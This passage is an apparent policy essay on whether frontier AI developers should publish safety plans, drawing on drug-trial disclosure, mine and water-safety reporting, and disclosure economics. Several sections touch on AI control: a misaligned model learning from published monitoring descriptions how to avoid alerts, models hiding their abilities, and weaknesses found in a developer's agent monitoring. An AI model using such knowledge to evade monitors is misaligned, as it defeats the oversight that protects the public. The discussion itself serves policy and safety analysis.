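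The Cochrane team published its findings in April 2014, based on the full reports of 20 trials of oseltamivir. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that it prevented serious complications. Doctors in the trials reported fewer cases of pneumonia among patients who took the drug, but few of the trials required an X-ray or another firm diagnosis. The effect disappeared in the trials that used a more detailed form for recording pneumonia. The drug also caused nausea and vomiting more often than the published articles had led many doctors to expect.

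Roche disputed these conclusions, as did other researchers. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, whose work Roche funded through an independent foundation, analysed data on individual patients in nine trials, concentrating on those with confirmed influenza, and again found fewer complications and hospital admissions. The Cochrane team had counted everyone who received the drug, partly because doctors often can't tell who has influenza when they prescribe it, and partly because the team suspected that the drug interfered with the antibody test used to confirm infection. In 2017 the World Health Organization demoted the drug on its list of essential medicines. A larger pooled analysis in 2023 found no clear reduction in hospital admissions, even among infected patients.

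The argument continued after full disclosure, but both sides could now argue about the same trials. Before, one side had to rely on Roche's summary. The case also showed that a regulator can hold important evidence without other officials acting on it. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had reviewed the original trials, never accepted that Tamiflu prevented complications and said so on the label. Other American health officials still cited the 2003 article when they recommended the drug.

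### The European Medicines Agency's policy

In October 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing clinical study reports for new medicines without waiting for anyone to request them. The policy covered applications submitted from January 2015, including those later rejected or withdrawn. The first reports appeared in October 2016. Anyone can read them on screen, and registered users can download them, but readers may not use them commercially or try to identify patients.

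Companies propose two kinds of redaction. They remove details that could identify patients, sometimes including long passages about individual cases. They can also ask to remove commercially confidential information, but they have to justify each passage, and the agency decides. In the first year, the agency rejected most of the proposed commercial redactions, and those it accepted affected about 0.01% of the published pages. In 2020 the EU's highest court supported this approach in cases about requests for similar documents, ruling that companies cannot treat study reports as confidential by default and must show how releasing a particular passage would harm them.

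In December 2018 the agency stopped publishing new reports under the policy because it was moving from London to Amsterdam after Britain voted to leave the EU. It made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Publication resumed in September 2023, at first for medicines with new active substances, and the agency has been extending it to other applications in stages. The agency never introduced the planned second phase, which would have given researchers access to data on individual patients, so an analysis like that of Dobson and colleagues still requires the company's cooperation.

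The reports also aren't published until the agency has decided on the medicine or the company has withdrawn it, so independent researchers can correct mistakes but not prevent them. The prospect of publication still affects the company, which knows as it writes a report that critics may read it.

### What carries over to AI

Banking regulators publish their verdicts on filed plans, and this is the easiest practice to copy. A regulator can tell the public whether it found a secret document convincing without releasing the document. California's Office of Emergency Services could in principle do this for the summaries of internal use that it receives. A short letter stating that a developer had not explained how it monitors its internal models would reveal little to a rival or a thief.

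The office would need people who could read the summaries quickly. Banking regulators assigned teams of five or six to each of the largest banks' plans and still took about nine months on average to send feedback. Anthropic has revised its scaling policy so often this year that a regulator working at that pace would be commenting on rules the company had already replaced.

European drug regulators' approach to redactions would also work well for frontier AI. The EMA makes companies justify each commercial redaction and then decides whether to accept it, whereas under SB 53 the developer decides what to redact from its published documents. Frontier developers would have a stronger public safety case than drug makers for some redactions, so a regulator might approve more of them, but the developer would still have to explain each one.

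The Tamiflu case also suggests that the evidence behind a summary can reveal more than the summary. METR's check of Anthropic's staff survey was a small example, but METR needed Anthropic's cooperation, much as the Cochrane team needed Roche's before it could ask a regulator instead.

Reading rooms would work less well for frontier AI plans. They protect the chemical industry's worst-case scenarios mainly by making it slow to gather thousands of plans, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A visitor could read all their plans in a day or two and note down the most dangerous details. The rules for local residents also have no obvious equivalent, because a frontier model does not endanger one town more than another.

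The biggest difference is that AI developers have few agreed measures to report against. A bank divides its capital by its risk-weighted assets and compares the result with a legal minimum. A bank with $9 billion of top-quality capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 9%, twice the basic international minimum of 4.5%. A drug maker has to state before a trial what it will measure and how, so a reader of the full report can check whether it changed that plan after seeing the results. Anthropic's rating of a risk as "low" has no unit, and each AI developer that signs the EU's Code defines its own risk tiers, so the same tier number may mean different levels of risk at different companies.

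Agreed measures can also mislead. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio was above 12%, well over the minimum. But the rules let the bank leave out about $15 billion of losses on bonds it intended to hold until they matured. Those losses, which the bank had disclosed in its public accounts, were nearly as large as its shareholders' entire stake. Similarly, everyone in the Tamiflu dispute agreed that pneumonia mattered, but the trials recorded it differently.

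Living wills have no such ratio. Regulators have to judge whether a plan is "credible" for an event that has not happened, which makes living wills the closest of these filings to an AI safety plan. Hill called the FDIC's own standard for judging plans "highly subjective", and the agency now proposes to drop it. Developers would probably make the same complaint about an AI regulator that graded safety plans by judgement alone.

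The EPA's method may be a better template, since it fixes the assumptions without requiring anyone to agree on an acceptable level of risk. An AI regulator could ask every developer what its most capable internal model could do if all monitoring failed for 24 hours, and specify the tools and computing power the model is assumed to have access to. The answers would be rough, and developers would still need tests that their models could not recognise as tests. But readers could compare the answers, and a developer could not avoid the question by choosing a milder scenario.

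## Whether mandatory disclosure changes what companies do

The law requires banks, chemical plant operators and drug makers to file their plans and evidence. Whether such laws improve companies' behavior is a separate question. Economists have worked out what a company would disclose voluntarily, and several researchers have measured what companies did after a law required disclosure.

### Why silence can give a company away

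In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who can prove how good its product is will usually do so even if no law requires it, because buyers draw conclusions from silence. Milgrom's survey of the subject, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), opens with an investor watching a company present audited accounts, an earnings forecast and its new technology before a share offering. The investor should wonder what else the managers could have shown.

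Suppose readers score developers' safety plans from 0 to 100, with the scores spread evenly. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If every company stays silent, readers assume each plan scores the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, readers know that the silent ones are all below 50 and assume each scores 25. Every company above 25 then gains by publishing, and this repeats until only the company with the lowest score has nothing to gain.

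Companies keep many secrets, so the argument must leave something out. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia proposed that the missing piece was the cost of disclosing proprietary information, which *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines as information whose release reduces the present value of the company's future cash flows. A plan from which rivals could learn what to build next would be an example. In Verrecchia's model, as set out in Zhu's lecture slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, disclosure lowers the company's value by a fixed amount *c*, and managers withhold anything below some threshold *x*.

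The full model also allows for investors' dislike of risk, but the example works without that. Readers give a silent company the average of all scores between 0 and *x*, which is *x*/2. A company that publishes gets its true score minus the cost. The company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

*x* − *c* = *x*/2, and therefore *x* = 2*c*.

| Cost of publishing | Who stays silent | What readers assume about a silent company |
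|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | Companies below 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Companies below 50 | 25 |
| 40 | Companies below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

If publishing costs 10, silence is still a sign of a bad plan. If it costs 40, a company with a good plan worth 75 would get 35 by publishing and 40 by staying silent, so it stays silent. More than a third of the silent companies then have better than average plans. Companies that redact contracts before going public, even though this lowers their share price, seem to be making a similar calculation.

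How much companies lose by publishing their plans also determines what a disclosure law would achieve. If they lose little, most have already published, and the law mainly exposes the bad plans. If they lose a lot, the law reveals far more plans, but many of these are decent ones that companies had a sound reason to keep private.

### Where the argument fails for AI developers

The argument assumes that a company can prove its score. A developer can prove that it has a safety framework by publishing it, but it can't prove that the framework will work. The threat of lawsuits over a false prospectus makes a company's claims a little more credible, but mainly when they are statements of fact.

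Readers also have to know that a silent company is withholding something. Suppose publishing is free, but half the companies have never assessed their plans, and readers cannot tell which half. The unassessed plans would score 50 on average. A company that has found its plan scores below about 41 then gains by staying silent, because readers will assume that silent companies score about 41 on average. Such a company benefits if outsiders believe it never assessed its plan.

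The assumption that silence hurts a company seems even weaker. The four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey this year each got an F for existential safety. None of them is likely to have lost many customers because of the grade.

Readers may not agree on which plans are good. A promise to halt training after a failed test might score 90 with a safety researcher and 30 with a fund manager, and the fund manager's opinion affects the share price. Disclosure also harms some developers more than others, contrary to the example's assumption. The developer with the best methods may have the most to lose by describing them, in which case its silence could even be a good sign. Companies can also publish only the flattering parts of their plans.

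The argument works best for simple facts that an outsider can verify and that every company is known to have. Much of a frontier developer's planning is nothing like that, so the public probably can't rely on companies to volunteer the weakest plans.

### Mine-safety records in annual reports

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, which also created living wills for banks. The section required mine owners registered with the SEC to list their safety violations in their annual and quarterly reports, and to file a Form 8-K within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

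The federal mine-safety agency had already been publishing inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But the website listed them mine by mine, and few people visited it. The law gave investors no new facts, but it made each company add up its violations and report them where shareholders would see them.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 companies the rule covered with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC, before and after the law. Citations, the notices that inspectors issue for violations, fell by about 11% per hour of inspection in the first group relative to the second. Injuries fell by 13%. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9%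 of revenue.

The reporting rule is more likely than the disaster itself to have made listed companies more careful. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for the ten years before the law, and had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The disaster could still be the cause, because the owner of Upper Big Branch was listed and the accident may have frightened other listed companies.

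Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger, its shares fell 0.41% on average (median 0.20%), or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. Mutual funds, especially those that advertised socially responsible investing, also reduced their holdings. Investors reacted more strongly to these filings than to the same kind of citation published only on the agency's website.

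This study is the most encouraging of the group for supporters of requiring AI developers to report incidents to investors. But the mine owners were reporting the findings of government inspectors, who must visit every underground mine at least four times a year. Frontier developers face no comparable inspections, so their filings would contain only the incidents they had found and chosen to count. The mine rule also linked violations to named companies. California's yearly totals of AI incidents will omit company names, so investors will not be able to use them to decide which shares to sell.

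### Violations by water suppliers

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send or show their customers a yearly report that lists any breach of drinking-water standards. The rule is a hard test for disclosure, because customers who dislike the report can't switch to another supplier.

Bennear and Olmstead, in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail an annual water-quality report to every customer, cut their total violations by between 30% and 44%. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, puts the drop in more severe health violations at 40% to 57%.

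*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) is a later, national study of 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. Under the law, suppliers with up to 500 customers only have to provide the report on request. Those with more must publish it (in a local newspaper, for instance), those with at least 10,000 must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online. The study matched suppliers above each cut-off with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed. Having to publish the report cut health violations by about 33%. Among 1,000 suppliers, that would mean roughly 80 violations a year instead of 119. The effect appeared immediately and lasted until the data ended.

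The two studies disagree about why suppliers improved. The Massachusetts study found an effect from mailing reports to customers. If customers' anger drove the improvement, mailed reports should work better than newspaper notices, and suppliers in richer or more educated areas should probably respond more. The national study found no consistent sign of either. Baker and colleagues think it most likely that staff learned to run their systems better once they had to account for each violation every year, but could not test this directly.

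If they are right, a disclosure rule can work even when hardly anyone reads the disclosures. A developer that has to write down every three months how it monitors its models might notice that it doesn't monitor some of them. California's sealed summaries could have this effect without the public seeing one.

There is reason for some caution about the 33% estimate, though. The effect disappears in one version of the analysis that leaves out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so larger suppliers may account for much of it. The analysis also includes only violations that suppliers detected and states reported, and government auditors found that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research found that some Massachusetts suppliers timed or repeated their water samples to avoid a violation, and Baker and colleagues could not check for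 this nationally.

Chlorine kills microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer. A water supplier worried about its yearly report could add more chlorine, which would prevent the violations that alarm customers most while increasing a danger they notice less. The researchers looked for this and found no rise in by-product violations, but these were rare, and regulators at the time covered only one main group of by-products. An AI developer would have more room for this kind of trade-off, since it could improve its results on the tests it publishes and neglect the risks it has no test for.

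### Were the cuts in toxic releases real?

After the Bhopal disaster, Congress made American factories report how much of certain chemicals they released each year. The EPA has published the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory since the late 1980s. Between 1988 and 1994 reported releases fell by more than 45%, and the EPA described the programme as one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health. Supporters of disclosure have cited the programme ever since.

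This case is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with, and the factories reported the figures themselves.

Reported releases can fall more than actual releases because a factory that uses less than a set amount of a chemical doesn't have to report it. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, give the example of a factory that reports releasing 500 pounds each of two chemicals one year. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and drops just below the threshold for the second. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, but it may have released 995. Massachusetts asks factories how much of each chemical they use and why they stopped reporting it. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used this information to estimate that up to 40% of the state's reported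 decline may have come from factories falling below the threshold. That is an upper limit because it assumes they kept releasing as much as they had last reported.

The figures that factories did report may also be inaccurate. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared them with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. They also tested the figures against Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of real measurements in which far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. People who guess or invent figures tend to miss this pattern. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit it, although the monitor readings did. This mismatch could result from careless estimates as easily as from lies.

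Some of the cuts were surely real, but disclosure may not have caused them. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied oil refineries, which reported some of the most dramatic reductions. Refineries did become much cleaner, but largely because ordinary rules limited other air pollutants, and the equipment that removes those also removes some of the toxic ones. Earlier studies had found that share prices fell when the inventory came out, but they treated each company's result as independent even though all the data appeared on the same day. Once Bui corrected for this, the effect on oil companies was no longer statistically significant.

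She thought the inventory had helped, most likely because state and local governments used it to write stricter rules. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* similarly concludes from a set of case studies that environmental disclosure works best when it has legal consequences, and that persuasion and market pressure do much less. This conclusion fits California better than it fits the SEC. OpenAI's published framework mattered more once the state could seek a fine for breaking it.

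The EPA's estimate is more favourable. Factories reported 480,000 projects to reduce pollution at the source between 1991 and 2023, and the average project cut releases by 16% in its first year, after allowing for changes in production and regulation. This is decent evidence that the projects reduced releases, but it doesn't show that factories started them because they had to publish their releases.

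### Rules that make companies write a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states went beyond the inventory and required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals and to file public progress reports. This is closer than the inventory to what AI laws now require, and the results were better. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied just over 31,000 factories and found that those required to plan cut their releases by 30% more than those that were not. They were also more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at the source.

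The study measured releases with the same inventory, so some of the 30% may again come from factories dropping below the threshold, though the extra prevention work suggests that not all of it does. As with the water suppliers, the requirement to do the work may have mattered as much as the requirement to disclose it.

Stavins and Miller also say this sort of rule should work better than a fixed limit when risks are hard to measure, companies differ a lot from each other, and regulators know much less than the companies do. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. But Stavins and Miller add that planning has to be closely connected to reducing the risk. A factory manager who traces where a solvent goes will usually find some that is being wasted, whereas a developer that plans carefully for a model hiding its abilities may finish the plan and still have no reliable way to detect this.

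### The case that nobody reads

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known attack on mandated disclosure in their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good" in a short statement of the book's argument under the same title.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, mainly criticize legally required disclosures to ordinary people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or an operation. They argue that these disclosures can help only if legislators pick the right facts, the company assembles and explains them, and the reader notices, understands and uses them. Most people don't want to study every decision they make, and there are too many disclosures for them to do so. Ben-Shahar and Schneider counted 49 disclosure documents at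 a typical mortgage signing. Richard Posner, an eminent American judge, said he signed the documents for his own home loan without reading them.

They also think disclosure does harm. Some of their examples carry over to AI more easily than others:

- Required information crowds out useful information. Almost nobody will find the important sentence in Anthropic's risk factors without help.
- Compliance costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, so it favours the large. SB 53 mostly avoids this, since its main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.
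- A company that has given the warning may feel free to behave worse, and may be safer from lawsuits. Buyers of Anthropic's shares would struggle to complain that nobody told them about catastrophic risk.
- Legislators who have passed a disclosure rule may feel that they have dealt with the problem. California's lawmakers dropped independent audits from SB 53 and kept the reports.

The last of these seems the most serious for AI. Companies resist disclosure rules least, and a legislature that could have required an outside audit may settle for requiring companies to publish a web page. This effect is hard to test because nobody knows whether California would have passed the stricter bill if disclosure had not been available as a compromise.

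*TMI?* (Bubb 2015), a review of the book, accepts much of the criticism but not the conclusion that lawmakers should presume against disclosure. Bubb would rather test each rule and keep the ones that work. One of his examples is a study of Starbucks, where posting calories on the menu cut average calories per transaction by 6%. Customers did not become measurably better at knowing how many calories things contained, which is presumably how lawmakers meant the rule to work, but they became more likely to mention calories or health when explaining what they bought.

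### Specialists who read for everyone else

The usual reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that the public doesn't need to read a disclosure if someone competent does. A handful of reviewers, not patients, read the Tamiflu trial reports. Fund managers read the mine owners' filings, and Nicholas Zinner followed one paragraph of Anthropic's prospectus through three versions.

This answers a good part of the objection. The professors wrote mainly about borrowers, patients and shoppers, and a risk report from Google DeepMind is plainly not meant for them. There are also so few frontier developers that a small number of persistent readers can follow the whole industry's disclosures, which would be impossible with mortgages.

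But specialists can take years to notice something in disclosed data, as happened with a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon. The factory reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Some forms of chromium cause cancer, and there were schools downwind. The figures were public on the EPA's website, yet there was no outcry. Reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, found them only when they set out to map cancer risks from factories across the country.

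The reporters then discovered that the figures were wrong. Boeing had counted the chromium it bought, most of which had ended up on aeroplanes or in its filters. The EPA had asked the factory about its data, but did not investigate further after the factory said it was accurate. The reporters could show the mistake only because Oregon's own regulators require companies to submit the calculations behind their figures. When ProPublica contacted the 200 factories that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk, 109 replied, and 29% of those noted errors.

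The reporters read the disclosures on everyone's behalf and improved the record, but they needed a year, a team, and a second set of documents that the federal disclosure rule did not provide. Someone who doubts a number in a developer's system card has no equivalent of Oregon's file. METR got something like it for Anthropic's staff survey and found a miscount, but only because Anthropic let it ask.

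Specialists also need a way to act on what they read. Funds could sell mining shares, and states could tighten rules on toxic chemicals. The Midas Project found apparent breaches of OpenAI's framework but could not fine the company.

### How disclosure can spoil its own source

The studies of mines, water and chemicals deal with things that exist whether or not anybody writes them down, such as miners' injuries. Planning documents are different, because people who expect outsiders to read them can change what they write or stop writing them.

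The mildest way companies could respond to mandatory disclosure is by wording their plans more carefully. Lawyers drafting a prospectus already prefer to describe what a company may do rather than promise what it will do, and a law that exposed internal plans would give them a reason to edit those too. Managers would still need to decide what to build, so they might move their frank discussions to conversations or to memos addressed to a lawyer.

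In 2008, as legal and regulatory scrutiny of Google grew, the company set its internal chat system to delete messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. Its "Communicate with Care" training taught staff to avoid phrases that might interest a competition regulator, such as "market share". It also taught them to copy in a lawyer and ask for legal advice when they wrote about certain sensitive contracts, which could make the messages legally privileged.

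A company that expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant records. Google kept its employees' emails but let individual employees decide which chats to save, even after the lawsuits had begun. Judges in three US antitrust cases criticised it:

| Case | Finding on Google's records | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play app store (Judge James Donato, 2023) | Google failed to take reasonable steps to preserve chats | The jury could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google |
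| Internet search (Judge Amit Mehta, 2024) | Google had trained staff, rather effectively, not to create "bad" evidence | No sanction |
| Online advertising technology (Judge Leonie Brinkema, 2025) | Google showed "systemic disregard" for the rules on evidence and misused legal privilege | No sanction |

Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail. In his case, Google's lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of documents as privileged, then had to review them again and hand them over. Google changed its chat settings for employees who had a duty to preserve records in February 2023, years after the first of these suits began.

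The instruction to Donato's jury applied Grossman and Milgrom's argument, since it let jurors assume that the messages Google could not produce were unfavorable to it. It was also the only real penalty in the three cases. Google still lost all three on liability, which suggests that a large company can't keep everything important out of writing, though nobody can know what the deleted chats contained.

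These cases concern lawsuits. A law requiring publication might have a weaker effect, because companies would know in advance what they had to disclose, or a stronger one, because every document of a certain kind would be published, not just those a future opponent requested. None of the studies of mines, water or toxic chemicals measured whether managers wrote less.

Companies could avoid disclosure under the AI laws much as they could under the toxics inventory, where a factory could keep a chemical off the record by using slightly less of it. SB 53 requires developers to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses less has less to summarise. Its framework must still cover these risks, and it must follow that framework, so it can't do nothing, but it could replace a written analysis with a meeting.

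Frontier developers would find it harder than most companies to work without records, because their AI agents leave logs and hundreds of people have to coordinate a large training run. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development. A lawyer who had studied the Google cases might well advise against keeping such records, because an opponent in a future lawsuit could demand them.

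## The costs of publishing plans and ways to limit them

If managers write less because outsiders may read it, everyone loses information, including the company. Publishing the plans they do write can also reveal the company's methods to rivals, help thieves, speed up a race in AI development, invite lawsuits or spread dangerous knowledge. Each of these objections applies to some part of a planning document, so their strength depends largely on whether a rule can withhold those parts and release the rest.

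### What rivals could copy

Suppose a developer tries ten ways of training its models more cheaply, at $100 million each, and one of them works. A rival that reads the plan can go straight to that one and save $900 million, even if the plan contains no code. A company that expects rivals to copy it also has less reason to pay for such experiments, so there may be fewer discoveries. Verrecchia's model predicts that when publishing costs this much, even companies with good plans will keep quiet.

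Most of what outsiders want to know about safety is less useful to a competitor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people still oversee it. It rates only two as highly sensitive to disclose: how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, and how a company divides its computing power. It rates the sensitivity of seven others as low or low to moderate, including staff surveys and tests of whether the company's monitoring would catch sabotage. A rule about who can halt a training run would not help a competitor build a better model, and the public would probably benefit if the competitor copied it.

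The objection therefore applies strongly to publishing a research agenda or a computing budget, but much less to publishing the safety conditions attached to them. Under most current rules, the company decides which parts of a plan fall into each group.

### What attackers and models could learn

A description of how a company monitors its models also shows what it doesn't monitor. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that this could help misaligned models as well as human attackers. A model might find the description in its training data or through a web search, then avoid behavior that triggers an alert.

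Some secrecy about how developers monitor AI agents is reasonable for now. A security system can be safe even when everyone knows how it works. A good cipher, for example, has a public design, and only its key is secret. Monitoring of AI agents has not reached that standard, since a single METR researcher found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch it when it misbehaves. A company can usually describe its alignment practices without helping anyone attack the model. For safeguards, it can publish a general account and send the details to reviewers through secure channels. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because an agent that works on a company's own code may already be able to read more about its monitoring than any public report would contain.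 In that case, the company's internal access rules matter more than its publications.

Secrecy can also hurt defenders. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could secure their software. Nondisclosure agreements then prevented them from sharing what they learned about critical flaws. Anthropic added exceptions in May after Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained, according to his office's press release, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

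### Whether a published timetable speeds up the race

If one developer's plan showed an automated researcher arriving in June, a competitor that had set aside four months for safety tests might cut them to one. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that a company may feel compelled to shift more computing power to internal research if it sees a rival do so.

Publishing plans could push rivals to move faster, but developers already publish the dates most likely to do this. OpenAI has published dates for its automated researcher, and Anthropic has for systems that could do the work of whole research teams. Developers disclose less about delays, failed tests and the conditions under which they would stop, and this information could reduce the pressure on rivals to speed up.

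Secrecy can also drive a race, because competitors assume the worst. In the late 1950s, fear of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles helped drive an American build-up, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of them. More openness would have helped in that case because the fear was false. If a rival really is ahead, though, publishing that fact could drive the race, as the objection predicts.

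Some safety commitments depend on knowing what rivals are doing. Anthropic's July promise to delay applies only while it has a clear lead, and it may often be unable to confirm that it has one. If its competitors disclosed more, Anthropic would have fewer excuses for not keeping that promise.

### Written estimates in court

Suppose two developers have equally weak monitoring, but only one has estimated in writing that it would miss one sabotage attempt in 20. After an accident, a victim's lawyer can use that estimate to show a jury that the company knew about the weakness, but has nothing comparable against the other company. If the law makes companies publish their estimates, the lawyer can find this one without discovery. Charnock and colleagues mention a related danger, that companies may examine their own practices less closely if they have to disclose what they find.

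Legislators could solve part of this problem by requiring companies to estimate the risk. They could also restrict how courts use the estimate. American pilots, for instance, can report their own mistakes to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. An AI law could similarly bar lawyers from using a good-faith risk estimate as proof of negligence, but still let them use the facts of the accident. This could protect a company that estimated a high risk and went ahead anyway, so the law would need an exception for recklessness.

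### Findings too dangerous to publish

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the US government. They are withholding their methods, which attackers could use. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported the weaknesses.

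In July Anthropic had made the opposite choice and published, in *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, an attack on a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and another on a shortened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Both decisions fit a rule of publishing a method if nobody can yet do harm with it, and otherwise publishing only that the problem exists and what people should do about it. A safety plan rarely needs to include a method that people could use to do harm, so this objection justifies removing little more than a few pages.

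### What to disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues try to separate what the public can see from what it can't. They deal with internal use, where outsiders know least, and cover any model that works on tasks shaping the company's own research, training or infrastructure. This includes models that customers can also use, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by releasing a model.

| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk | Remedy |
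|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from released ones; scores on public tests of research ability; share of computing power | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress inside the company | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to speed up | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish summaries |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work unsupervised | Shows where an accident could happen and how large it could be | Reveals how the company works; may attract criticism | Publish a general account; give trusted outsiders the details |
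| Safety measures | How the company monitors models; how it has tested the monitoring | Reassures outsiders and lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers; may embarrass the company | Publish alignment practices; send details of safeguards through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how it responds to worrying behaviour | Lets outsiders judge whether the rules are adequate | May embarrass the company; lets it point to rivals with weaker rules | Publish summaries; let reviewers keep some findings confidential |

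One proposal would start with four questions that its proponents think would place little burden on companies. What worrying behaviour does the developer watch for, and how would it respond? How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones? What safety measures apply to the internal models? What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review? Developers would update their answers every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly.

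The table assigns a remedy to each risk, which is useful because most arguments about transparency treat "the plan" as one thing that a company either publishes or doesn't. A reader's comment on the Transformer article complained that calls for transparency had become a mantra and asked for practical mechanisms, and the table is a start on one.

The remedy for embarrassment is the least convincing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep unflattering findings about governance confidential to make companies more willing to cooperate. It probably would, but disclosure works partly by embarrassing companies. Mine owners, for example, seem to have become more careful partly because investors could see their violations. If a developer has no protection for whistleblowers, publishing that fact doesn't help thieves or rivals.

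Charnock and colleagues also let developers decide, for now, which details go in the public version. European drug regulators make that decision themselves, and the same table would be more effective if an AI regulator used it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify the answers, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. That seems optimistic, since the record can only count against a company if somebody can compare it with what happened.

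### One figure for three readers

The share of computing power that a developer uses to run its own models internally is one of the more sensitive items and also one of the more informative, but it isn't among the four priorities. Chan and colleagues expect internal use to grow faster than customer use if AI agents are taking over a company's research, whereas the two should rise together if the company is simply growing.

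Here is an invented developer's computing power in arbitrary units.

| Use | June | December |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 525 |
| Experiments and tests | 150 | 225 |
| Running models internally | 100 | 300 |
| Serving customers | 350 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Within internal use, monitoring of the company's own agents took 20 units in June and 30 in December.

**For the public**, the developer could publish ranges three months later, stating for example that between 15% and 25% of its computing power went to internal use in December, up from between 5% and 15% in June. This hides the total, which rivals would most like to know. It also obscures the size of the increase, which could be anything from almost nothing to 20 percentage points. Narrower ranges would inform the public better but also reveal more to rivals.

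The company could give an outside reviewer the exact percentages and the breakdown of internal use. The reviewer would see that internal use had doubled from 10% to 20% of the total, while customers' share had fallen from 35% to 30%. More importantly, monitoring had dropped from a fifth of internal use to a tenth. The company may have found a more efficient way to monitor, or it may have expanded its use of agents without adding enough monitoring. Unlike readers of the public range, the reviewer would know to ask which had happened.

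A regulator could be given the absolute amounts, a forecast for the next quarter, and the right to inspect the logs. It would see that internal use had tripled while customer use grew by 29%. It could check the total against the number of chips the company rents or owns, and so notice if the company had left out a large project. It could also add up the figures for all developers.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for this measure, possibly as industry-wide figures. Such figures hide what each company does, but if the regulator published them, they would offer little protection because there are so few frontier developers. A company that devotes 10% to internal use and sees an average of 20% across four companies can work out that its three rivals average about 23%. It can't tell which of them is furthest ahead, but it might speed up anyway.

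All three readers would depend on how the company classifies its work. An agent's work debugging a training run could count as training or as internal use, and a company that wanted a lower internal-use figure would choose training. The regulator would therefore have to define the categories in advance.

### The proposal to publish almost all research

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) favours "targeted transparency". A developer would tell selected staff and government agencies about a system's abilities and safeguards before using it internally, but would not have to tell the public. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled the effect of Anthropic's November delay, recommends much broader disclosure. In its AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down and jointly regulate frontier AI under Plan A. The group's preferred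 version of the plan includes "total research transparency", and the group also sets out three alternatives.

| Variant | Who can see the research | New methods the group expects to leak |
|---|---|---|
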